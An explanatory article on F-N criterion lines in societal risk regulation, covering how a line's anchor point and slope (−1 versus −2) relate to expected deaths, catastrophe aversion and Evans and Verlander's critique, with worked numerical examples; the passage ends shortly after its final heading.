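# What the slope of an F-N criterion line says about aversion to mass-casualty accidents

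## What is an F-N criterion line, and what do its anchor point and slope fix?

An F-N curve shows how often an activity may cause fatal accidents of different sizes. It plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against the number of deaths, N, with both axes logarithmic. Engineers draw these curves for chemical plants, dams, flood defences and transport. Some curves are forecasts for a single site. Others summarise accident records, as in *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which covers rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001.

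A criterion line is a limit that a regulator draws on the same graph. An activity fails if its curve rises above the line at any N. The regulator defines a straight line by choosing its slope and one point it passes through. The slope sets how much rarer accidents must become as they get larger.

Simpler measures of risk don't show how many people a single accident could kill. Individual risk is the yearly chance that one particular person dies. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that it can be the same for an event that harms one person and an event that kills more than 100. *Definition of Risk*, part of a TU Delft textbook, explains that the average number of deaths per year also cannot distinguish many small accidents from a few very large ones.

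### From accident types to a curve

An invented chemical store has four possible accidents. On average, a leak kills one person once in 250 years, a fire kills five people once in 1,000 years, and an explosion kills 20 once in 5,000 years. A toxic cloud reaches the houses nearby and kills 200 once in 50,000 years. Written as yearly frequencies, these are the values of f(N), the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people. Adding the frequencies up the table, starting with the largest accident, gives F(N).

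| Accident | Deaths N | f(N) per year | F(N) per year | N × f(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 | 0.004 | 0.00522 | 0.004 |
| Fire | 5 | 0.001 | 0.00122 | 0.005 |
| Explosion | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00022 | 0.004 |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

F(N) also has a value at death tolls that no accident produces. No accident at the store kills exactly 12 people, but the explosion and the toxic cloud each kill 12 or more, so F(12) is 0.00022, the same as F(20). The curve is therefore a staircase, flat from 6 to 20 deaths and from 21 to 200, and zero above 200.

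Logarithmic axes give every tenfold change the same length, whether from 1 death to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. On ordinary axes, the toxic cloud would be too close to the bottom of the graph to see, because F(200) is 261 times smaller than F(1).

Definitions vary slightly between sources. The glossary in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* uses "more than" N deaths instead of "N or more". For the store, the two wordings give different frequencies only at the four death tolls in the table. At N = 1, "more than" excludes the leak and lowers the frequency from 0.00522 to 0.00122, and at N = 200 it excludes the toxic cloud and lowers the frequency to zero. Some authors plot a yearly probability instead of a frequency, and the two are nearly equal when accidents happen much less than once a year.

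The last column of the table adds up to 0.017 expected deaths per year from the store, or about one death every 59 years on average. Safety engineers call this total potential loss of life (PLL), which NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines as the expected number of fatalities in a specific population per year. Dividing this total by the number of people exposed gives their average individual risk. If 1,000 people live or work within reach of the store, their average risk is about 1 in 59,000 a year.

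Expected deaths can also come straight from the F-N curve, by adding F(N) over every whole number of deaths:

- N = 1: 0.00522
- N = 2 to 5: 4 × 0.00122 = 0.00488
- N = 6 to 20: 15 × 0.00022 = 0.0033
- N = 21 to 200: 180 × 0.00002 = 0.0036

The total is again 0.017, because adding up the values of F(N) counts each accident's frequency once for every person it kills. The toxic cloud's frequency, for example, is part of F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(200), so the sum includes it 200 times. In symbols, the sum of N × f(N) equals the sum of F(N).

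This sum is the area under the curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* gives the example of a system with one accident that kills 10 people with a yearly probability of 0.01 and another that kills 100 with a yearly probability of 0.001. Both the area and the expected deaths come to 0.2 a year. The two match only on linear axes. The logarithmic axes of published F-N charts stretch small death tolls and compress large ones, so expected deaths can't be judged reliably by eye from those charts.

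### One point and a slope

A straight criterion line has the formula

C(N) = k/N^α

and an activity passes if F(N) ≤ C(N) at every N. The constant k is the limit at one death. The exponent α determines how fast the limit falls: a tenfold rise in N divides the allowed frequency by 10^α, which is 10 if α = 1 and 100 if α = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log C(N) = log k − α log N

On logarithmic axes, the criterion line is straight with slope −α, so α is its steepness. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* describes the line by its slope and its height at N = 1, but any other point on the line would work too. If a regulator sets an anchor point, a death toll N₀ with an allowed frequency C₀, then k = C₀ × N₀^α, and this point and α together determine the whole line.

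The best-known British anchor point comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a single major industrial activity, HSE proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 (0.0002) a year. As Stanley and colleagues note, one point does not define a line. The slope of −1 appears in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on major-hazard sites. The point and slope together give k = 0.0002 × 50 = 0.01, so the line is 0.01/N.

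With the same anchor and a slope of −2, k = 0.0002 × 50² = 0.5, and the line is 0.5/N². The comparison below divides the chemical store's F(N) by the limit from each line, so a ratio above 1 is a failure.

| N | F(N) | 0.01/N | Ratio | 0.5/N² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00522 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.00122 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.00022 | 0.0005 | 0.44 | 0.00125 | 0.18 |
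| 200 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | 0.0000125 | 1.60 |

Four checks are enough. F(N) stays flat between these death tolls while the limit falls, so a step that exceeds the limit anywhere exceeds it at its right-hand end.

The same store passes against 0.01/N and fails against 0.5/N². To pass the steeper line, its operator would have to reduce the frequency of the toxic cloud from once in 50,000 years to once in 80,000. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, measure how intolerable a system is by its largest ratio of actual frequency to the frequency the line allows. The store's largest ratio is 0.61 against the first line, at five deaths, and 1.60 against the second, at 200 deaths.

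It would be easy to conclude that the steeper line is simply the stricter one. But consider a workshop whose only possible accident kills two people, once in 50 years. Its frequency of 0.02 is four times the limit of 0.005 on the line 0.01/N, so it fails. On the line 0.5/N² the limit at two deaths is 0.125, and the workshop passes easily. Dividing one formula by the other shows why: the limit on the steeper line is 50/N times the limit on the shallower one, hence lower above 50 deaths and higher below. (It would also be a mistake to read k = 0.5 as a regulator's considered view that one fatal accident every two years is fine. The figure is a by-product of extending a line from 50 deaths back to one.)

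If the lines are instead anchored at one death, the steeper line is stricter at every death toll above one. TU Delft's *FN Curve* is an exercise about a town between two seismic faults. An earthquake on one fault has a yearly probability of 0.1 and would kill 10 people, and an earthquake on the other has a yearly probability of 0.01 and would kill 100. So F(10) is 0.11 and F(100) is 0.01. With k = 1, as in the exercise, a slope of −1 sets limits of 0.1 at 10 deaths and 0.01 at 100. The town is 10% over the first limit and exactly at the second. With the same anchor, a slope of −2 lowers the limits to 0.01 and 0.0001, so the town is at 11 times the limit for 10 deaths and 100 times the limit for 100.

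The slope alone does not determine how strict a criterion is. For the chemical store's toxic cloud, a slope of −2 through the 50-death anchor gives a limit of 1 in 80,000 a year. If the regulator instead keeps the limit of 0.01 a year at one death and draws the line through that point with the same slope, the limit for the same accident is 1 in 4 million a year.

### Regions and cut-offs

Many regulators use two lines to separate three regions of risk. In HSE's framework, a risk above the upper line is intolerable, and HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. A risk between the lines is tolerable if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask the operator to reduce it further. HSE set the lower line 100 times lower than the upper one, at 0.0001/N.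 The chemical store lies between the two lines at all four of its death tolls, so its operator would still have to meet the ALARP requirement after passing the 0.01/N test.

Besides the height at one death and the slope, TU Delft's *Safety Standards* lists an optional cut-off in frequency or in deaths. A vertical cut-off at a maximum N is a separate decision from the slope, and it excludes accidents above that size however rare they are. A chart can also end without a cut-off. The chart that Stanley and colleagues draw from the HSE criteria covers 1 to 1,000 deaths, but the formula 0.01/N can be continued beyond 1,000, whether or not HSE considered accidents that large.

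### Cumulative and non-cumulative slopes

A slope of −1 for F(N) is not a slope of −1 for f(N). Suppose an activity's F-N curve lies exactly on 0.01/N at every whole number of deaths. The frequency of exactly N deaths is the difference between neighbouring values:

f(N) = F(N) − F(N+1) = 0.01/N − 0.01/(N+1) = 0.01/(N(N+1))

For all but the smallest N, f(N) is close to 0.01/N². It is about 0.000091 at 10 deaths and about 0.00000099 at 100 deaths, which is about 92 times smaller. A cumulative slope of −1 therefore corresponds to a non-cumulative slope of roughly −2, and a cumulative slope of −2 corresponds to roughly −3. In general, f(N) is close to αk/N^(α+1) when N is large.

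TU Delft calls a cumulative line with α = 1 risk neutral, meaning roughly that only expected deaths count, and one with α = 2 risk averse. A slope of −2 on a plot of f(N) corresponds to the risk-neutral cumulative line, so it would be a mistake to label it risk averse.

Grouping the data can hide the difference. On the line 0.01/N, accidents that kill 10 to 99 people have a total frequency of 0.0009 a year, and those that kill 100 to 999 have a total frequency of 0.00009. The frequency falls only tenfold from one band to the next because each band is ten times as wide as the one before it. A non-cumulative chart with bands like these will therefore also show a slope of −1.

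The letters on a chart don't reliably show which kind it is. Düzgün, in *F-N Curves, Social Aspects and Risk Acceptability*, uses "F-N" when the vertical axis is a frequency and "f-N" when it is an annual probability, which is a different distinction. *Societal fatality risk levels*, a teaching page from Charles Sturt University, treats "F/N" and "f:N" as two names for the same curve. Both kinds of chart are in official use in dam safety. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in the journal *Hydropower & Dams*, F-N charts are the most common choice among authorities that weigh risk explicitly, while the US Bureau of Reclamation uses f-N charts, and the choice can affect the result of a dam's evaluation. The safe course is to check whether the vertical axis counts accidents with N or more deaths, as it does for the British line 0.01/N, or accidents with exactly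 N.

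## In what sense is a slope of −1 neutral about expected deaths?

TU Delft calls a slope of −1 "risk neutral", which implies that one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one each. The label is exactly right for an activity that can have only one size of accident. But most activities can have accidents of many sizes, and two such activities can come equally close to the line even though one has several times the expected deaths of the other.

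### One size of accident

A single-outcome system is a simplified activity whose only possible accident kills a fixed number of people, N. If that accident happens F times a year, the expected deaths are F × N. On the line k/N the allowed frequency is F = k/N, and therefore

F × N = k

at every point on the line. With k = 0.01, the line allows an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years, one that kills 50 once in 5,000 years (the HSE anchor point), and one that kills 1,000 once in 100,000 years. Each of these comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one death per century on average. Høj makes the same point about single events: wherever they lie on a line with slope −1, they carry the same risk.

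The identity also covers systems that are off the line. Dividing the actual frequency by the limit gives F ÷ (k/N) = F × N/k, which is the expected deaths divided by k. The workshop in the previous section, which kills two people once in 50 years, has 0.04 expected deaths a year and is at four times its limit. For single-outcome systems, then, testing against k/N is the same thing as limiting expected deaths to k, and no other slope has this property. (With a slope of −2, F × N on the line is k/N, which shrinks as accidents get larger.)

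### A curve along the whole line

Now take an activity whose F-N curve lies on the line at every whole number of deaths, up to a largest possible toll Nmax. It passes, just barely, at each of those points. Its expected deaths are the sum of F(N), which is

k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/Nmax)

The sum in brackets is a harmonic sum. For all but the smallest Nmax, it is very close to ln Nmax + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm. The area under the curve 1/x from 1 to Nmax is ln Nmax, and the sum exceeds it by about 0.577 because it adds whole steps instead of measuring a smooth area.

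| Nmax | Harmonic sum | Expected deaths per year, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.098 |
| 1 million | 14.39 | 0.144 |
| 8.3 billion | 23.42 | 0.234 |

The sum has no upper limit, because every doubling of Nmax adds at least another half. For example, 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four terms (1/5 to 1/8). But the sum grows very slowly. Even if the largest accident could kill the whole world population of 8.3 billion, the expected deaths would be about 23 times k. With a slope of −2, the expected deaths level off at about 1.64k.

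Each tenfold increase in Nmax adds about 2.3k expected deaths a year, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Each tenfold band of accident sizes also contributes roughly that amount. On the curve with k = 0.01 and Nmax = 1,000, accidents that kill 10 to 99 people contribute 0.0226 expected deaths a year and those that kill 100 to 999 contribute 0.0230. The two contributions are almost equal because the larger accidents are ten times rarer but kill about 255 people on average instead of 25. Accidents that kill fewer than ten contribute 0.0193. The remaining 0.01 comes from accidents that kill exactly 1,000, which have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year because the curve stops there.

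This equal division makes the slope neutral in a second sense, because it doesn't concentrate the permitted deaths in small accidents or in large ones. *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry* (Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen, 2015) describes aversion to catastrophes as the principle that major accidents should account for only a small proportion of the total risk. The curve above falls well short of that, since accidents that kill 100 or more people account for 44% of the expected deaths.

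### How a riskier activity can pass while a safer one fails

An activity whose F-N curve follows the whole line, ending at 1,000 deaths, has 0.075 expected deaths a year and passes. A system whose only possible accident kills 10 people, with a frequency of 0.002 a year, has just 0.02 expected deaths a year but fails, because its frequency is twice the limit of 0.001 at 10 deaths. An authority applying the line strictly would approve the first activity and prohibit the second, which kills about a quarter as many people on average.

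Changing only the shape of the curve can produce the same reversal. Suppose a third activity also has 0.02 expected deaths a year, but these deaths are spread over accidents of every size from 1 to 1,000, with F(N) proportional to 1/N. F(N) is then about 0.00267/N, which is 27% of the limit, so the activity passes.

| Activity | Expected deaths per year | Largest ratio to 0.01/N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
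| Curve along the whole line to 1,000 | 0.075 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Workshop, 2 deaths at 0.02 a year | 0.040 | 4.00 | Fail |
| 10 deaths at 0.002 a year | 0.020 | 2.00 | Fail |
| 0.02 expected deaths spread from 1 to 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.27 | Pass |
| Chemical store | 0.017 | 0.61 | Pass |

A risk-neutral regulator would be indifferent between the two activities with 0.02 expected deaths each, but the F-N test scores one 7.5 times worse than the other. Høj gets the same factor by comparing two systems that both just meet the line, one with 0.01 expected deaths and the other with 0.075, and concludes that he cannot recommend F-N criterion lines for evaluating risk. Although the line weighs accident sizes evenly, the test penalises an activity whose expected deaths are concentrated at one size.

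There are limits to how far the test and the expected deaths can diverge. Suppose an activity fails at some death toll M, so that F(M) is above k/M. An F-N curve never rises as N grows, so F(N) is also above k/M at every smaller toll. Adding those M values gives more than k. Any activity that fails therefore has more than k expected deaths, and any activity with k or fewer must pass. In the other direction, an activity that passes cannot have more expected deaths than the curve along the whole line. For the line 0.01/N and a largest toll of 1,000, this leaves three cases:

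- At 0.01 expected deaths a year or fewer, an activity always passes.
- Above 0.075, it always fails.
- In between, the result depends on the shape of its curve.

The upper bound on expected deaths depends on Nmax, so a regulator who doesn't know the largest possible death toll can't infer a firm limit on them from compliance with the criterion line.

Maritime regulators have used the harmonic sum in reverse, to derive a criterion line from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Skjong and Eknes outlined an approach to setting such criteria in *Societal risk and societal benefits* (2002), when the International Maritime Organization was beginning to develop risk-based rules. Spouge and Skjong later updated it for the European Maritime Safety Agency in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (2015). They begin with airlines, which had about 0.73 passenger deaths per $1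 billion of passenger revenue in 2012. A ferry with 1,000 passengers earns about $50 million a year from tickets, so at the airline rate it would have 0.0365 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the harmonic sum for 1,000 people, about 7.5, gives a line of roughly 0.005/N. They put the intolerable line ten times higher, at 0.05/N, and the negligible line ten times lower.

Dividing by 7.5 assumes that the ship's curve follows the line all the way to 1,000 deaths. If it does, the ship's expected deaths match the airline benchmark. A ship whose only possible accident kills 100 people would reach the same line with less than a seventh of the benchmark. If that accident had a frequency of 0.001 a year, the ship would be at twice the intolerable limit, with 0.1 expected deaths a year. But a ship whose curve ran along the whole intolerable line would pass with 0.37.

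### Evans and Verlander's criticism

In the standard critique, *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) point out that an F-N test is a minimax rule. It ranks each option by its highest ratio of F(N) to the limit and prefers the option for which that ratio is smallest. The rest of the curve has no effect on the ranking.

The chemical store from the previous section shows how this can affect a safety budget. Its largest ratio is 0.61, at five deaths. Eliminating the toxic cloud would reduce expected deaths by 0.004 a year, nearly a quarter of the store's total, but would lower the largest ratio only to 0.60. Cutting the frequency of the five-death fire by a tenth would lower the ratio to 0.56, even though it would reduce expected deaths by only 0.0005 a year. An operator who wanted to lower the largest ratio with the least effort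 would work on the fire.

Valuing the two improvements by the deaths they prevent reverses the order. Spouge and Skjong calculate that it is worth spending about $7 million to prevent one statistical death at sea. At this value, eliminating the toxic cloud is worth $28,000 a year and the fire improvement is worth $3,500. They also cite Evans and Verlander for the more general finding that F-N criteria tend to lead to higher fatality risks than cost-benefit optimisation without them.

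Evans and Verlander consider their second objection more serious. They argue that the test is "incoherent", meaning that it gives inconsistent verdicts on the same risks when they are presented differently. Their consistency condition concerns two systems that a regulator could assess separately or together. If both are tolerable, both intolerable or both exactly at the limit when assessed separately, the combination should receive the same verdict.

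Evans and Høj give a counterexample with the line 1/N. One system has an accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and another has an accident that kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01 a year. Each is exactly at its limit, so each scores 1. Since each system has its own allowance of 1/N, the combined allowance is 2/N, and the scores for the combination are:

- At 10 deaths, F(10) = 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 and the limit is 0.2, giving 0.55.
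- At 100 deaths, F(100) = 0.01 and the limit is 0.02, giving 0.50.

The joint score is the larger of these, 0.55, but consistency requires 1. The accidents have not changed. The score is below 1 because the combined system's allowance at 100 deaths includes the 10-death system's allowance, which that system does not use.

The spare allowance is large enough that two systems that fail separately can pass together. If both accidents become 50% more frequent, each system scores 1.5 and is intolerable by itself, but the two combined score 0.825 and pass. A company with two failing sites could therefore comply by persuading the regulator to treat them as one activity with a doubled limit.

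Keeping the limit at 1/N instead of doubling it doesn't solve the problem. The numbers are the same as for TU Delft's town between two seismic faults, where each earthquake would pass alone but the two together exceed the 1/N line by 10%. Any fixed limit per activity, including a limit on expected deaths, has this weakness, because an operator can split one activity into two and claim the allowance twice. Spouge and Skjong warn that giving every passenger ship the same criterion could lead owners to replace a large ship with several small ones, and might increase the total risk. Their remedy is to make the limit proportional to passenger capacity, so that two 1,000-passenger ships have the same combined allowance as one 2,000-passenger ship. This scaling removes the incentive to split, but not the drop from 1 to 0.55, because that drop already assumes that allowances add up.

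A limit on expected deaths passes the consistency test. In the counterexample, each system has 1 expected death a year and a limit of 1, so together they have 2 expected deaths and a limit of 2. Expected deaths add up in this way whatever the mix of accident sizes.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. The regulator assigns a disutility to each size of accident, multiplies it by the frequency f(N), and adds up the results. If the disutility is proportional to N, this is the same as minimising expected deaths. A regulator who thinks that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each can instead assign a disutility that rises faster than N, and the totals will still add up consistently across systems. Evans and Verlander's criticism is therefore compatible with catastrophe aversion, but it favours stating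 that aversion as a weight on each accident rather than through the shape of a line.

### The line as a screening test

Someone defending F-N lines can accept this arithmetic and reply that it discredits only a use of the line that careful regulators avoid. On this view, the line is a screening test that assessors use to decide where to look, and the decision also depends on expected deaths, costs and benefits. Spouge and colleagues recommend treating maritime F-N criteria as guidelines because a ship whose curve is above the line may offer opportunities to reduce risk, but its risk isn't necessarily unacceptable. According to Spouge and Skjong, the place where the curve crosses the line also identifies the range of death tolls, and so the type of accident, to concentrate on. A single figure for expected deaths doesn't contain that information.

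Some regulators use both an F-N line and a figure for expected deaths. Spouge and colleagues list Austrian rules for road tunnels that combine an F-N line, starting at 10 deaths, with a level of 0.001 expected deaths per tunnel per year. Germany also has both, with a level of 0.0062 expected deaths per kilometre of tunnel per year. The Austrian and German lines have a slope of −2. France has only a figure for expected deaths. HSE has also used expected deaths alongside its F-N criteria.

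How much a second test helps depends on what happens to an activity that fails the first. Suppose a regulator adds a limit of 0.05 expected deaths a year to the line 0.01/N and requires activities to meet both. The curve that follows the whole line, with 0.075 expected deaths a year, now fails, as it should. But the system that kills 10 people at a frequency of 0.002 a year still fails, despite having only 0.02 expected deaths a year, because it must also meet the line. The regulator can avoid this only by treating the F-N result as a prompt for closer study, as Spouge and colleagues suggest. That is easier to do with a lower line than with one that marks risks as intolerable.

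Adding a line with slope −1 to a limit on expected deaths also gives no special protection against large accidents. Under the same two tests, a system that has accidents killing one person at a frequency of 0.02 a year and a system that has accidents killing 1,000 people at a frequency of 0.00002 a year both meet the limit of 0.05 expected deaths a year and exceed the line by a factor of two.

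## What does a slope of −2 add?

A slope of −2 separates the two systems that 0.01/N treats alike. Under 0.01/N², the system that kills one person at a time still has accidents at twice the allowed frequency. But the limit for 1,000 deaths falls to 1 in 100 million a year, so the system that kills 1,000 people at a time has accidents at 2,000 times the allowed frequency.

### From F × N to F × N²

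For a single-outcome system on the line k/N², the allowed frequency is F = k/N², and therefore

F × N² = k

at every point on the line. An accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer, so its expected deaths, F × N, are ten times lower. The table uses k = 0.001, the value that TU Delft gives for the Dutch line for industrial installations.

| Deaths N | Allowed frequency per year | Expected deaths per year, F × N | F × N² |
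|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

If a criterion line with a slope of −2 allows a system that kills one person at a time to cause an average of one death per 1,000 years, it allows a system that kills 1,000 at a time to cause an average of only one death per million years.

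If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, F × N² is also the variance of the number of deaths per year, which measures how widely the yearly toll scatters around its average. An accident that kills one person once in 100 years and an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years both average 0.01 deaths a year, but the variances are 0.01 and 1. For single-outcome systems, a slope of −2 limits the variance, just as a slope of −1 limits the average. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, likewise connect a squared penalty on deaths with measuring risk by variance.

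### How much each death counts

Single-outcome systems on a criterion line are exactly at the limit, whether they kill one person with frequency k or N people with frequency k/N^α. The regulator finds these two systems equally tolerable, even though the single-death accident may happen N^α times as often. On this reading, one accident with N deaths counts as much as N^α single deaths, and each death in it counts N^(α−1) times as much as a single death.

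With α = 1, every death counts once, but with α = 2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts 100 times, so the accident counts as much as 10,000 single deaths. A regulator who took this literally would prefer 9,999 accidents that each kill one person to one accident that kills 100.

| Slope | 10 deaths count as | 100 deaths count as | 1,000 deaths count as | Weight per death at 1,000 |
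|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| −1.2 | 15.8 | 251 | 3,981 | 4.0 |
| −1.4 | 25.1 | 631 | 15,849 | 15.8 |
| −1.5 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 31.6 |
| −2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

At a slope of −1.5, each death in an accident with 1,000 deaths counts about 32 times, compared with once at −1 and 1,000 times at −2. This weighting is much closer to that of −1, even though −1.5 looks halfway between the two on the chart.

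In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson compares two risks with equal expected deaths. Exactly one person dies on the roads every day, while trains have a 1 in 155 chance each day of an accident that kills 155. Under a definition he takes from the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, the train risk is "more catastrophic" because the same expected deaths come from a larger possible toll. Keeney's definition only ranks the two risks, while the slope sets how much more a regulator should care about the trains. The train risk counts 2.7 times as much as the road risk at a slope of −1.2, 12 times as much at −1.5 and 155 times as much at −2.

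Høj turns the weights into money, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for a single death. At −2, an accident with 1,000 deaths then costs 7 trillion francs, of which only 7 billion is the ordinary value of the deaths. For comparison, he puts the yearly output of all the world's countries at under 100 trillion francs. (At −1.2, the same accident would cost about 28 billion.)

### The sums along the whole line

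Now take an activity whose F-N curve lies on k/N² at every whole number of deaths up to Nmax. Its expected deaths are

k(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/Nmax²)

The harmonic sum for a slope of −1 grows without limit, but the sum for a slope of −2 never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. It is bounded because each term 1/N² after the first is smaller than 1/(N−1) − 1/N. Those differences add up to less than 1, so the whole sum stays below 2.

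If we weight each accident by N² instead of N, going from N−1 to N deaths adds 2N − 1 to the weight, so the sum of N² × f(N) equals the sum of (2N − 1) × F(N). On the line of slope −2, each term of the second sum is k(2/N − 1/N²), and the total is close to k(2 ln Nmax − 0.49) for all but the smallest Nmax.

| Nmax | Expected deaths, as a multiple of k | N²-weighted sum, as a multiple of k |
|---|---|---|
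| 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.550 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.635 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.644 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.645 | 17.9 |
| 8.3 billion | 1.645 | 45.2 |

Each tenfold increase in Nmax adds about 4.6k to the weighted sum. Large and small accidents therefore contribute about equally to the weighted harm, just as they do to expected deaths on a line with slope −1.

On a −2 line that ends at 1,000 deaths, accidents that kill fewer than ten people account for 88% of the unweighted expected deaths. Accidents that kill 100 or more account for about 1%, compared with 44% on the −1 line.

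A slope of −2 also limits expected deaths, even if nobody knows how many people the worst accident could kill. Any activity that meets the criterion 0.001/N² has at most 0.001645 expected deaths a year. Every slope steeper than −1 sets a similar limit. If k is the line's value at N = 1, the limit is about 5.59k for a slope of −1.2, 3.11k for −1.4 and 2.61k for −1.5. When the slope is close to −1, expected deaths along the line approach the limit slowly as the largest possible toll rises. At −1.2, they reach only 4.34k if the line ends at 1,000 deaths.

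The drawback of a slope of −2 is that an activity with k or fewer expected deaths a year may fail the line k/N², whereas it always passes k/N. For example, suppose a system's only possible accident kills 1,000 people and happens once in 100 million years. The system has 0.00001 expected deaths a year, a hundredth of k for the line 0.001/N², but the accident's frequency is ten times the limit.

A steeper slope does not by itself mean fewer deaths either. The line 0.5/N² is more lenient than 0.01/N below 50 deaths. An activity whose curve follows 0.5/N² up to 1,000 deaths has 0.82 expected deaths a year, 11 times as many as one whose curve follows 0.01/N.

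### A check against exposed populations

Trbojevic's 2005 comparison of European risk criteria tabulates the exposed population that fits each line at a given individual risk. At an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, that population is 9,763 for the line 0.01/N and 163 for the line 0.001/N².

The sums above reproduce both figures, if the activity's curve follows the whole line and its worst accident could kill everyone exposed. With n people exposed, expected deaths are n × 0.00001 a year, and the right n is the one at which this equals the sum along the line up to n deaths:

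- For 0.01/N, the harmonic sum up to 9,763 is 9.764, which gives 0.0976 expected deaths a year. That is 9,763 people at 1 in 100,000 each.
- For 0.001/N², the sum of squares up to 163 is 1.639, which gives 0.00164 expected deaths a year. That is 163 people at the same individual risk, with a small remainder that isn't enough for a 164th.

The slope explains only part of the gap, because the two lines also have different values of k. By the same calculation, the line 0.001/N would fit a population of 715. The lower k therefore reduces the population from 9,763 to 715, and the steeper slope reduces it further to 163.

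For larger populations, the F-N line becomes the stricter limit. Suppose 5,000 people live within reach of a plant. An individual risk limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would allow 0.05 expected deaths a year. Meeting the F-N line of 0.001/N² as well would require an average individual risk of no more than about 1 in 3 million a year.

### Catastrophe aversion and risk aversion in economics

TU Delft calls a slope of −2 "risk averse", but economists normally use that term for someone who prefers a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The usual explanation is a curved utility function, in which each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, so losing $50 would hurt more than gaining $50 would help. This attitude concerns her own money or consumption, whereas the N^α weight concerns how deaths are grouped into accidents.

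Rheinberger and Treich observe that economic models of climate catastrophe usually treat society as if it were one person with a curved utility function over consumption. They propose defining catastrophe aversion in terms of deaths instead. Under their definition, a regulator is catastrophe averse if she prefers the less spread out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths.

Their example is the US President and Vice President travelling to the same ceremony. Suppose each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. If they fly together, the chance that both die is 0.001. If they fly separately, the chance that exactly one dies is 0.001998 and the chance that both die is one in a million. Under either plan, each traveller faces the same risk and the expected number of deaths is 0.002, so neither traveller's own aversion to risk gives a reason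 to prefer one plan. With N² weights, flying together scores 0.004 and flying separately scores about 0.002, so a catastrophe-averse planner would put them on separate planes.

There is still a formal resemblance, because N^α with α above 1 is also a curved function, and anyone who minimises its average is risk averse about the number of deaths in the decision-theory sense. But Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, separate how strongly a person feels about an outcome from her attitude to taking risks, and argue that conventional measures of risk aversion mix the two. Two regulators could therefore draw the same line for different reasons. One might choose α = 2 because she thinks that losing 100 people at once does far more harm to a town than 100 scattered deaths, even if both were certain to happen. The other might count every death equally but dislike gambling with large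 numbers of lives.

*Use of risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a 1980 report from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes societal risk aversion as a preference for many small accidents that kill 100 people in total over one accident that kills 100. Another report from the university, *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, argues that the attitude in some proposed criteria is weaker than risk aversion as decision theorists commonly define it. The boundary therefore need not be straight on logarithmic axes. A curve expresses the same attitude as long as its slope is always below −1.

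A criterion can reflect one of the two attitudes without the other. In an invented example, the slope is −3 up to 10 deaths and −1.1 beyond that. An accident with 9 deaths then counts as 729 single deaths, one with 10 counts as 1,000, and one with 11 counts as about 1,111. One large accident always counts for more than several small ones with the same total deaths, so the criterion reflects the attitude that the 1980 report describes.

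An accident that is equally likely to kill 9 or 11 people has an average weight of 920, while one that would certainly kill 10 has a weight of 1,000, so a regulator using these weights would prefer the uncertain accident. A risk-averse decision maker would prefer the certain 10 deaths, and N² weights give that result (100 against an average of 101). A straight line with slope −2 therefore sets the exact relative weight of every pair of accident sizes, in addition to expressing a preference for small accidents over large ones.

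### The test does not add up weighted harm

The N^α weight is an interpretation of the line. An assessor applying an F-N test does not multiply each accident by its weight and add up the results.

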